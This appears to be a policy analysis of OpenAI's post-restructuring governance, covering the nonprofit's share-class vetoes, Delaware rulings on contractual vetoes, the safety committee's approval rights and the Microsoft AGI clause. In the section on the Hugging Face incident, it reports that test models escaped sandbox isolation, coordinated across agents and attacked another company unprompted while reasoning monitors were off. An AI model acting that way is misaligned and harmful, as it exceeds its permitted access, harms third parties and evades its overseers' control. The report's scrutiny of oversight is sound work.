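A nonprofit can seek a veto through a general rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, the terms of a particular class of shares, or a separate contract. A general rule might require 80% of the votes to change the mission. A nonprofit with 26% of the votes could then block a change on its own, but would lose that power if its share fell to 20%. Share terms avoid this problem by giving the veto to whoever holds a certain class, however small. A contract gives the veto to a named party.

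| | General rule in the certificate | Terms of a share class | Separate contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Public | Public | Usually private |
| How to amend it | Board proposal and shareholder vote | The same, normally with the consent of the class if the change would harm it | Agreement between the parties |
| Binding on | The company, its directors and all shareholders, including later ones | The same | The parties that signed |
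| Remedy for breach | A court can declare the action invalid | The same | A court can award damages or order the company to comply |

OpenAI Group's vetoes belong to the holder of its Class N shares. Not for Private Gain locates them in Article IV of the certificate of incorporation, where prospective investors and buyers of the company can read them first. Chan Loui had preferred to put vetoes in a contract because a nonprofit might lose a veto attached to its shares if it sold them. OpenAI's arrangement mostly addresses that concern, since the Foundation can sell its ordinary shares and keep Class N.

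The remedy for a breach of contract probably matters more to a nonprofit than to an investor. A court can estimate how much money an investor lost, but nobody can sensibly estimate what humanity loses when an AI company abandons its mission. Paying the Foundation damages would not restore control over the technology either. A nonprofit with only a contract would have to ask a court to order the company to comply, ideally before the company acted, which is harder if the nonprofit doesn't know what the company is planning.

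A contract is also easier to weaken unnoticed, because the company and the nonprofit can change it privately, whereas a certificate amendment requires a public filing. However, the xAI case suggests that a public filing helps only if someone reads it.

### Delaware's rules on vetoes by contract

Founders of listed companies have often used contracts to keep vetoes over their boards. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, ruled one of these contracts invalid.

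The legal problem comes from section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law. As A&O Shearman's *Market Practice is Not Law* (2024) explains, the board manages a company's affairs unless the law or the company's certificate provides otherwise. The section makes no similar exception for contracts. Section 102(b)(1) lets the certificate limit directors' powers in almost any lawful way.

The 2024 case involved the investment bank Moelis & Company. Its agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, required his written consent before the board could take 18 kinds of action, including borrowing money, issuing stock and paying dividends, according to Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Common Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024). A pension fund that owned shares sued. In *Opinion Addressing the Validity of Provisions in a Stockholder Agreement*, the judge, Laster (2024),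 wrote that a court must uphold the law when a statute conflicts with the "seemingly irresistible force of market practice". He struck down the vetoes because they took away a significant part of the board's authority and were not in the certificate of incorporation.

He accepted that most of the same vetoes would have been valid in the certificate, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) points out. Later that year the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to a governance agreement at the software company N-able and found many of its provisions invalid.

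These rulings made a contractual veto risky for a nonprofit, and the risk grew with the number of decisions it covered. The Foundation's six vetoes are much narrower than Ken Moelis's 18 and leave everyday business to the board. They might have been upheld even in a contract, but putting them in the certificate removed the doubt. Delaware's attorney general later hired Moelis & Company as the independent financial adviser for her review of OpenAI's restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

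The Moelis decision caused such an outcry that Delaware's legislature quickly added section 122(18) to the corporation law. Since August 1, 2024, the section has allowed a company to agree with a shareholder not to take certain actions, or to take them only with someone's approval, despite section 141(a).

A nonprofit that wants to rely on this section must own stock in the company or be about to acquire some. The company's board must also set the minimum the company should receive in return. The contract can't do anything that would be unlawful in a certificate, and if it conflicts with the company's certificate, the certificate prevails.

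Because the certificate takes priority over contracts, a nonprofit with a contractual veto over model releases could probably no longer enforce that veto if shareholders later amended the certificate to give the company's own board the final say on releases. The nonprofit therefore also needs a right to block such amendments. The Foundation can block changes to Article III and changes that harm Class N, but its safety committee's right to approve releases comes from a separate contract. The memorandum does not clearly give the Foundation a veto over a certificate amendment that conflicts with that contract.

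In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Moelis decision and restored Ken Moelis's vetoes because the pension fund had sued too late. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the court considered the contract at most "voidable", since the company could lawfully have put the same vetoes in its certificate. A voidable contract stands unless someone challenges it in time, whereas a "void" one never has any effect. The fund should normally have sued within three years but waited nine.

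The court did not decide whether the vetoes had broken section 141(a). That question matters less now, because section 122(18) covers new contracts and most older ones, apart from those already in litigation when it took effect. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) adds that shareholders can still challenge the use of a veto in particular circumstances, even when it is too late to challenge the veto itself. For example, a nonprofit that blocked an investment the company needed to survive should expect a lawsuit over that decision.

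A nonprofit with even one share can now get a valid veto by contract. The veto is still better placed in the certificate of incorporation, because that document binds later shareholders and overrides any conflicting contract.

### Ways around the list

The phrase "disproportionately and adversely" leaves room for dispute. Suppose OpenAI Group wanted to relax its limits on removing directors, so that a simple majority of shareholders could dismiss the whole board at once. The company could say that this did not affect Class N, whose holder could still appoint and remove directors. The Foundation could reply that a right to appoint directors is worth little if investors can dismiss them the next day, and that this harms only the holder of Class N. The Foundation seems to have the better argument, but it might have to go to court to prevail.

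The clause also protects the Foundation only "in its capacity as a holder of Class N". If the company created stock whose holders were paid before all other shareholders, the Foundation's ordinary shares could lose value, but Class N would keep its powers. The Foundation would therefore have no veto under this clause, even if it lost billions of dollars.

Delaware law partly makes up for the narrow wording. By default, a class of shareholders can vote separately on any amendment that changes its special powers for the worse, even if the harm is not disproportionate. An amendment that cancelled Class N's right to appoint directors would therefore need the Foundation's agreement anyway. The harder cases are amendments that leave the right in place but make it less useful.

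Paragraph 7 does not require the Foundation's approval for many important decisions, including choosing OpenAI Group's chief executive, setting its research budget, lobbying against regulation and signing military contracts. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's safety committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the contract did not count as a safety or security matter, the Foundation may have had no veto over it.

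Some actions could have much the same effect as a sale without clearly being one. OpenAI Group might license its most advanced models to another company on generous terms, or let that company hire most of its researchers. It might also borrow against its technology, which the lender could then take if the company failed to repay. Ken Moelis's agreement covered borrowing, but the Foundation's list does not. Whether "sale of material assets" includes any of these deals depends on the full documents and ultimately on a court.

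The company can also change what its mission means in practice without changing the wording. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for sometimes describing its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. A veto over amendments can't prevent this. The veto over certificate amendments also doesn't cover the OpenAI Charter, because the Charter isn't part of the certificate, and paragraph 7 doesn't mention the Charter either.

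Under the memorandum, the Foundation's own mission will remain the same "as of the Recapitalization", which does not rule out a later change. The Foundation's board could in theory revise the charity's purpose and then approve the same revision for OpenAI Group. Charity law would make this difficult, and the attorneys general would probably object, but the veto would not prevent it, because the Foundation holds the veto.

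A longer list of vetoes would have drawbacks too. If the Foundation had to approve every loan, licence and senior appointment, it would in effect manage the company again, with a board of part-time directors. Investors had pushed for a simpler structure, and many would object to a veto over ordinary business. It is reasonable to reserve vetoes for decisions the Foundation can't reverse by changing the company's board. By that standard, however, the list should cover exclusive licences and large secured loans, since both can be as permanent as a sale.

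By September 2026 there was no public sign that OpenAI Group had taken any of the six actions without approval. A stock market listing would probably test several of the vetoes at once, because OpenAI Group would sell new stock and might rewrite its certificate and governance guidelines. The Foundation might find it hard to refuse approval. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) said that OpenAI had few other ways to raise the enormous amount of capital it needed. If the banks selling the shares asked for weaker vetoes, the Foundation's directors would have to weigh the mission against a serious risk to the company's finances.

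### Giving up Class N

The Foundation's board can end all six vetoes, along with its guaranteed power to appoint directors, in a single decision to relinquish its Class N stock. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the board decides when, "if ever", to do so.

The attorney general would have no veto over giving up the stock. The memorandum requires advance notice of certain actions, including a change of control. It does not name giving up the stock, but it would be hard to argue that this was not a change of control.

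The directors' fiduciary duty to the mission is a stronger obstacle, because giving up control for nothing would be hard to justify as serving the mission. Giving it up for money is easier to defend. Investors could, for example, offer the Foundation another 10% of the company, worth about $85 billion at the March 2026 valuation, in exchange for its Class N stock. The directors could argue that spending this money on medical research and AI safety would do more for humanity than vetoes they had never used. Critics would answer, as they did when OpenAI proposed a similar exchange in December 2024, that no amount of money can replace control over AGI.

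The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the vetoes. In September 2026, nine of the board's ten members also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, the company that the vetoes restrain. The Foundation might someday want to pass control to a better-qualified charity, or find that the vetoes no longer served any purpose. The memorandum could have allowed for this and still required the attorney general or a court to approve the change.

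## A veto over releasing models

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board has power over what OpenAI Group builds and when it releases its models. The committee can stop a model without first replacing anyone on the company's board. The six vetoes in paragraph 7 protect the Foundation's position in the company but don't cover these decisions.

### The committee's powers

The Foundation's board set out the SSC's authority in a written resolution on September 15, 2024. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee keeps this authority and remains part of the Foundation. Its job includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI's companies as they develop and deploy models.

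A committee that can only oversee and review can't block the company's actions, so the memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release.

The committee can halt a release even when the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. OpenAI writes those thresholds itself, so a committee that could only enforce them would be no stricter than the company chose to be. A model could also be dangerous in a way that nobody anticipated when writing the thresholds.

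The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and can't sit on OpenAI Group's. The computer scientist Zico Kolter holds the post. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything that board regularly receives, along with any other information it gets about AI safety and security. But if managers don't tell the company's directors about a problem, these rights don't help Kolter learn of it. The Foundation also has a wider right of access to research and staff, which might uncover the problem if someone knows what to ask for.

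The strength of the approval right depends on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum calls the right "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". If the committee used to approve every major release, it presumably still does, but if it usually heard about decisions after leadership had made them, it may be entitled to little more than that now. OpenAI hasn't published the 2024 resolution either, and Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked for both. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and to advance notice of any material change in the committee's authority.

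OpenAI also hasn't explained what counts as "safety and security". In the November 2025 interview with Whitmer for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin observed that if the committee's members can define the phrase themselves, they could put almost any condition on OpenAI's releases. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only the severe risks that OpenAI already tests for, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it might count only under the broader reading.

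The memorandum doesn't settle who would decide such a case. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on access to staff and resources, but paragraphs 9 to 11 contain no similar rule for the SSC's scope. Risks to teenagers have a separate paragraph, so OpenAI Group's lawyers could argue that those risks fall outside the committee's scope. The Foundation could answer that the attorney general only wanted to emphasize them.

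### One release, from test results to decision

Suppose OpenAI Group has finished a model and wants to launch it in three weeks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, staff test whether the model's abilities reach the High threshold or the more severe Critical threshold. This model reaches High for cybersecurity. The policy is not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

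The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group recommends monitoring how customers use the model and offering its strongest hacking abilities only to vetted security firms. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this advice. In this example, it accepts the monitoring but rejects the restriction because a competitor has just released a similar model without one.

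The SSC oversees that decision. It might ask how easily a customer could evade the monitoring, which would delay the launch while staff ran tests. It might require the company to restore the restriction. If it thought neither step was enough, it could halt the release, even though leadership had concluded that the model met the company's own standard.

| Step | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
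| Staff test the model | The policy, and the results OpenAI chooses to publish | Any results it leaves out |
| The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards | The group's role | Its advice on a particular model |
| Leadership decides | Its power to reject the advice | Whether it did so, and why |
| The SSC reviews the decision | Its power to require safeguards or halt the release | The contract, the information it received and how it voted |
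| OpenAI Group launches the model | The launch date and the safeguards OpenAI describes | Whether the SSC changed either |

It isn't clear whether the company can release a model if the SSC does nothing. An "approval right" suggests that the company needs the committee's consent first, whereas a power to require safeguards suggests that the committee has to intervene to stop a release. This matters because the committee's members are part-time directors, who may be slow to notice a problem or may disagree about it.

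In November 2025 the SSC had four members: Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four attended and split evenly, a motion to approve the model or to halt it would fail for lack of a majority. The tie would block the launch if OpenAI Group needed the committee's approval, but allow it if the committee had to vote to stop it.

The *Preparedness Framework* does not resolve this. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025. The text therefore predates the restructuring and doesn't reflect the powers the attorneys general wrote into the state agreements.

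### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, it had asked for information or more data "prior to final review", which also delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

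Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee examines models before release, as an approval right would require. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, because a company that needs the committee's agreement has good reason to answer its questions first. A veto can therefore affect many releases even if the committee never votes against one.

The published extracts of Kolter's testimony don't name the delayed models or say how long the delays lasted. The SSC had existed for more than a year before the restructuring, so some of the delays may have come before October 2025. Kolter was under oath, but he was also a director of an organization that Musk was suing, and showing that its nonprofit had real power probably helped OpenAI's case. The committee is not known to have refused a release outright. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI Group respects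 the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that would hurt its business much.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less encouraging answer at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain raises the concern that OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation this way. That may be reading too much into an answer about research staff, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a charity whose committee can halt the company's products.

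### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known safety failure since the restructuring involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, using isolated computers and fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

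The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They were mainly looking for answers to test tasks they couldn't solve, including some that no OpenAI model had ever solved. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions. Roughly 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 of them took part in the attack.

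OpenAI staff had several chances to stop the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it, and the tests resumed within days. The leaders handling the repair did not understand what the earlier messages meant. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

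OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

After the attack became public, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's summary of the findings, published on August 26, doesn't mention the committee.

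Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC knew about the earlier containment failures. The SSC probably didn't know about them, at least not in full. If the warnings from May had not reached the leaders who dealt with the July crash, they were unlikely to have reached a committee of outside directors.

### Whether the veto reaches training and testing

If the SSC's veto covers only releases, it could not have prevented this incident, because no release was involved. The Foundation has a fairly good argument, based on the memorandum, that the committee's power goes further. The committee oversees practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right covers safety and security actions "as described above", which seems to refer to both development and deployment. It may also require mitigation measures, a term broad enough to include switching on monitoring or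 stopping a test.

OpenAI Group could reply that the power to review general practices does not include the power to approve each experiment. Halting a release is the most drastic measure the memorandum names, and stopping a training run is arguably more drastic. The company could add that the contract follows earlier practice, and that the delays Kolter described all affected models awaiting review.

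The Foundation has the better reading, because the word "development" would otherwise add very little. But the contract may contain a narrower definition, and nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general can be sure without seeing it.

OpenAI's policy also treats some risks as arising before release. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. GPT-6 Astra was the first model this requirement applied to. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

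OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training and testing in August until it could move the work to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. The pause, the restart and the eventual release were all clearly safety decisions, but no known public account describes what the SSC did about any of them. The SSC may have insisted on the pause, approved a plan that managers had already chosen, or only been briefed.

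Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI promised to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but rated Astra Critical without doing so. OpenAI said in August that an update was coming. In the meantime, the SSC had no published standard for judging whether Astra's safeguards were good enough, although its power does not depend on having one.

Some AI safety experts think the greatest danger will come before release. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on September 9. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) warns that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves and improve so quickly that their developers lose control. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. A company could lose control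 in this way using only models it had not released.

Early design choices can also make a release veto less useful. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned the SSC and other OpenAI oversight bodies that it is becoming harder to monitor advanced models by reading their reasoning. They asked OpenAI not to pursue developments that would make it harder still. If the committee first considers such a change when it reviews a finished model, it must either accept the design or discard months of work. Objecting before training starts would waste much less work.

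Still, a handful of part-time directors could not sensibly approve every training run and test at a large AI company. There are too many, and the July tests restarted within days. The committee could instead set conditions for all runs and tests, such as a ban on testing advanced models without monitoring, and require staff to report any breach. An approval right over the company's practices seems well suited to setting such conditions.

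### OpenAI's changes and the critics' assessment

OpenAI has since adopted rules of roughly this kind. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during any training or testing that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier flagship. After a severe alert, the responsible staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

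OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of an advanced training run before continuing it. In November the company introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which is listed on its *Safety* page. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models offline and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

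No board committee could act that fast, so the company has to run controls like these itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which the company, on its own initiative, paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that tests had missed. The SSC could guarantee that managers won't loosen the controls when they become inconvenient, but only if the contract gives it power over internal controls.

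The September assessment by Not For Private Gain predates the autumn changes. It rated OpenAI as compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony, and presumed that the approval right was in place. But it called OpenAI Group "potentially noncompliant" with its directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety matters. It described the July incident as foreseeable and avoidable, and said that resuming the tests so soon after the crash seemed to reflect the wrong priorities.

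The incident is good evidence of poor monitoring and communication inside the company. It is weaker evidence that directors put profit first, since there is no sign that they made any of the decisions. It also provides little evidence about how the SSC used its veto, because the committee may never have had the chance to use it.

The critics also accuse OpenAI of weakening its safety policy. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of the *Preparedness Framework* because it mostly covers models released outside the company and omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI replies that the two documents apply together and that it will keep using the *Preparedness Framework* for the most serious risks.

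That answers the charge that OpenAI has replaced its stricter policy, but it doesn't address the difference in enforcement. Under California law, OpenAI faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks the newer framework, while the stricter promises in the older one remain largely voluntary. The SSC can require OpenAI Group to keep those promises even if no law does. This makes its veto more valuable, but it also makes it harder to interpret the committee's silence.

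A committee also needs people who will tell it when something is wrong. Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them in the autumn of 2026. In their letter, they deny having acted outside the company's norms and warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but the SSC has no known staff of its own, so it has good reason to find out whether those colleagues are afraid.

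They also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In November OpenAI announced that four organizations would place assessors inside the company. Under the terms described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one team of six people will spend four months studying models during training, testing and internal use. Their access will be limited, but they will have the right to explain the limits publicly. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the program fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

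Even a limited program could help the SSC, because the assessors will examine the stages of development where the committee's own information seems weakest.

### The annual mission report

The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. It doesn't give a date for the first report, but the natural deadline was late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI Group does not appear to have published one by early December.

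Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to include the contract's definition of safety and security, the dates and reasons for each delay the SSC required, and what the committee knew before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish most of this without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker. It might have to withhold some details of security flaws, but not the fact that the committee had asked for a delay.

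Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the SSC that way, and the report may not change this. OpenAI Group, the company the SSC oversees, will write the report, and the memorandum doesn't require it to mention the SSC.

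## Rights over AGI itself

The safety committee can halt the release of any model, whether or not it is called AGI. Until October 2025 the Foundation also held the right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. Not for Private Gain cites OpenAI's promise that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft and other investors could profit from technology developed before AGI.

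OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would *govern* AGI, which is not quite the same as owning it. A nonprofit that bargains over a technology nobody has built yet can ask for four different rights:

- to own it, which means holding the patents, the code and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- to decide when it exists
- to decide who may use or license it, and on what terms
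- to have access to it, for research or charitable work

Having one of these rights doesn't guarantee the others. A nonprofit that owns a system but has already licensed it to another company can't keep it off the market. A nonprofit with full power over the use of AGI may never get to exercise that power if somebody else decides when AGI has arrived.

### What OpenAI originally reserved

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) follows that idea through OpenAI's later announcements.

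Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology eventually ran through 2030. According to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, the only risk to that access was that OpenAI's board might decide the technology could outsmart humans and cut Microsoft off. The Foundation's board therefore held two of the four rights, to decide when AGI existed and what to do with it. It could sell AGI, give it away or, if that was better for humanity, not commercialize it.

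Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison describes a clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Not for Private Gain* describes rights that never extended to AGI, so Microsoft could presumably have kept selling the older models. That would have been a much smaller loss, especially if the first AGI was only slightly better than the model before it. The companies never published the contract.

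The board's power to declare AGI was also useful in negotiations. Fortune (2025) notes that Microsoft reportedly feared OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI had considered doing so after releasing a coding agent that could outdo an advanced human programmer. Those claims are unconfirmed, and programming alone falls far short of "most economically valuable work". But Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, so it had reason to want someone other than OpenAI to decide.

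### A definition in dollars

OpenAI's public definition of AGI gives no way to measure "most economically valuable work". In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, it would achieve AGI only when its systems were capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the profit figure as a condition in addition to outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work.

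The $100 billion figure makes more sense as a commercial term than as a measure of intelligence. Investors' profits were capped, and $100 billion was the point at which the earliest investors could collect everything they were due. Microsoft would therefore lose its claim on new technology only once it could expect to be paid in full.

The figure also made that loss unlikely. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so it would have had about two years to earn $100 billion before Microsoft's access ended anyway. The words "ability to generate" might have let the board rely on a forecast instead of waiting for the money, though Microsoft would probably have disputed the forecast.

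One source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. This contradicts what Holmes and colleagues reported, but the profit test was so strict that the two versions would have had much the same effect. Either way, the Foundation's right to keep AGI from Microsoft was probably weaker after 2023 than OpenAI's public promise suggested.

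### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement as part of the October 2025 restructuring. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The Foundation could therefore no longer withhold AGI from Microsoft by declaring that it had been achieved.

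The declaration still affected other terms. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI. On its earnings call the next day, Microsoft described these terms as lasting "until AGI or through 2030". The new agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, the agreement limited the computing power used for its models, though the limits were well above what leading models then used.

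A small part of the old reservation seems to have survived in the terms on research. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's definition of research included models meant only for internal use. So if OpenAI built AGI, kept it for internal use and had the panel verify it, Microsoft might have had no right to it.

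In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. They didn't publish the definition. If it still referred to early investors' maximum profits, it was out of date, because the restructuring had removed the profit caps.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the agreement again on April 27, 2026. It was at least their third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI had made a deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. Directions on Microsoft (2026), published by a firm that analyses the company, says Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action.

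The table gives the present terms, as Microsoft (2026) announced them, beside the earlier ones.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | Since April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2030, reportedly with an exception for AGI | Through 2032, including AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft | Terms not published | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
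| Other cloud providers | Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, the service developers use to build on its models | API exclusivity until AGI | OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to the panel | The announced terms no longer depend on it |

Microsoft also stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison and Directions on Microsoft read as the end of the AGI clause. They are clearly right about the payments, and the licence no longer mentions AGI either. But the announcement does not mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the panel may still decide when those rights end. Neither company appears to have announced another revision since.

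According to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company would have a frontier model "royalty-free, with all the IP rights" until 2032, and added that "we fully plan to exploit it".

The licence also limits what the Foundation can do with its other powers. If it replaces OpenAI Group's directors, the new ones must still honor the agreement. The safety committee has an approval right over OpenAI Group's actions but not Microsoft's, so it has no obvious way to stop Microsoft from selling a model it already has. The committee might be able to block the handover, since giving another company a dangerous model is plausibly a safety decision, but Microsoft could then accuse OpenAI Group of breaking the contract. The "safety guardrails" in the October terms might have resolved this, but the April announcement doesn't repeat them.

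### The trigger problem

When a right starts or ends at AGI, people have a reason to argue that AGI has or hasn't arrived, whatever they think of the technology. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have kept more of its revenue after AGI was declared, so it would have benefited from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

The older promise to the nonprofit gave some people at OpenAI the opposite incentive. If the board declared that a system was AGI, the company's most valuable product would come under the control of a charity that might refuse to sell it. Employees and investors with a stake in the business would have had good reason to argue that the system was only a very capable assistant, not AGI.

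Suppose a nonprofit has the right to govern AGI, and its company finishes a powerful system in January 2027. The system outperforms experienced professionals at 80% of desk work, weighted by wages, but can't do physical work. Desk work accounts for 60% of all wages. The system will earn $25 billion a year in profit.

It isn't clear whether a system that can do 80% of non-physical work, but no physical work, is AGI under OpenAI's definition. If non-physical work makes up 60% of all paid work, the system can do 48% of the total, just short of the "most" that the definition requires. If physical work doesn't count, it can do 80%, well over half. The two sides could honestly disagree, so a lot depends on what the contract uses as its trigger.

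| Trigger | Does the system count as AGI? | When the nonprofit's right begins |
|---|---|---|
| The board's judgment | Depends on how directors treat physical work | At once, later or never |
| An outside panel | The same question, for people with less at stake | After the panel has met and ruled |
| $100 billion in total profit | Not at first | The end of 2030 |
| Tests showing that it can do more than half of all paid work | No, at 48% | When a later version can do 84% of desk work |
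| A fixed date, such as the end of 2032 | Irrelevant | January 2033 |

The board can act fastest, and it can consider things nobody foresaw when drafting the contract. It might notice, for example, that a system with mediocre scores in accounting is extraordinarily good at AI research. But the other party has to trust the board. Microsoft apparently didn't, and a nonprofit would also have difficulty trusting a board dominated by the company's own managers.

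A panel addresses some of that distrust, although much depends on who chooses its members and what the company shows them. OpenAI did not name the members or specify their standard of proof in its October announcement. Under the announced terms, the panel would rule only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but a nonprofit would need the power to call on the panel itself in case the company never declared AGI.

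Accountants can check a profit figure, but profit is a poor measure of capability. In the example, the nonprofit gets control after the company has been selling the system for four years. A company could earn the same $100 billion from advertising on a much weaker model, while a dangerous system used only for internal research might earn nothing. The company could also delay the trigger by spending more on data centers.

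Tests follow the technology more closely, but the company can deliberately stay below the threshold. It could keep the example system at 83% of desk work, or 49.8% of all paid work, by not training it to do bookkeeping. Tests also go out of date, and someone then has to choose new ones, which brings back the argument about judgment.

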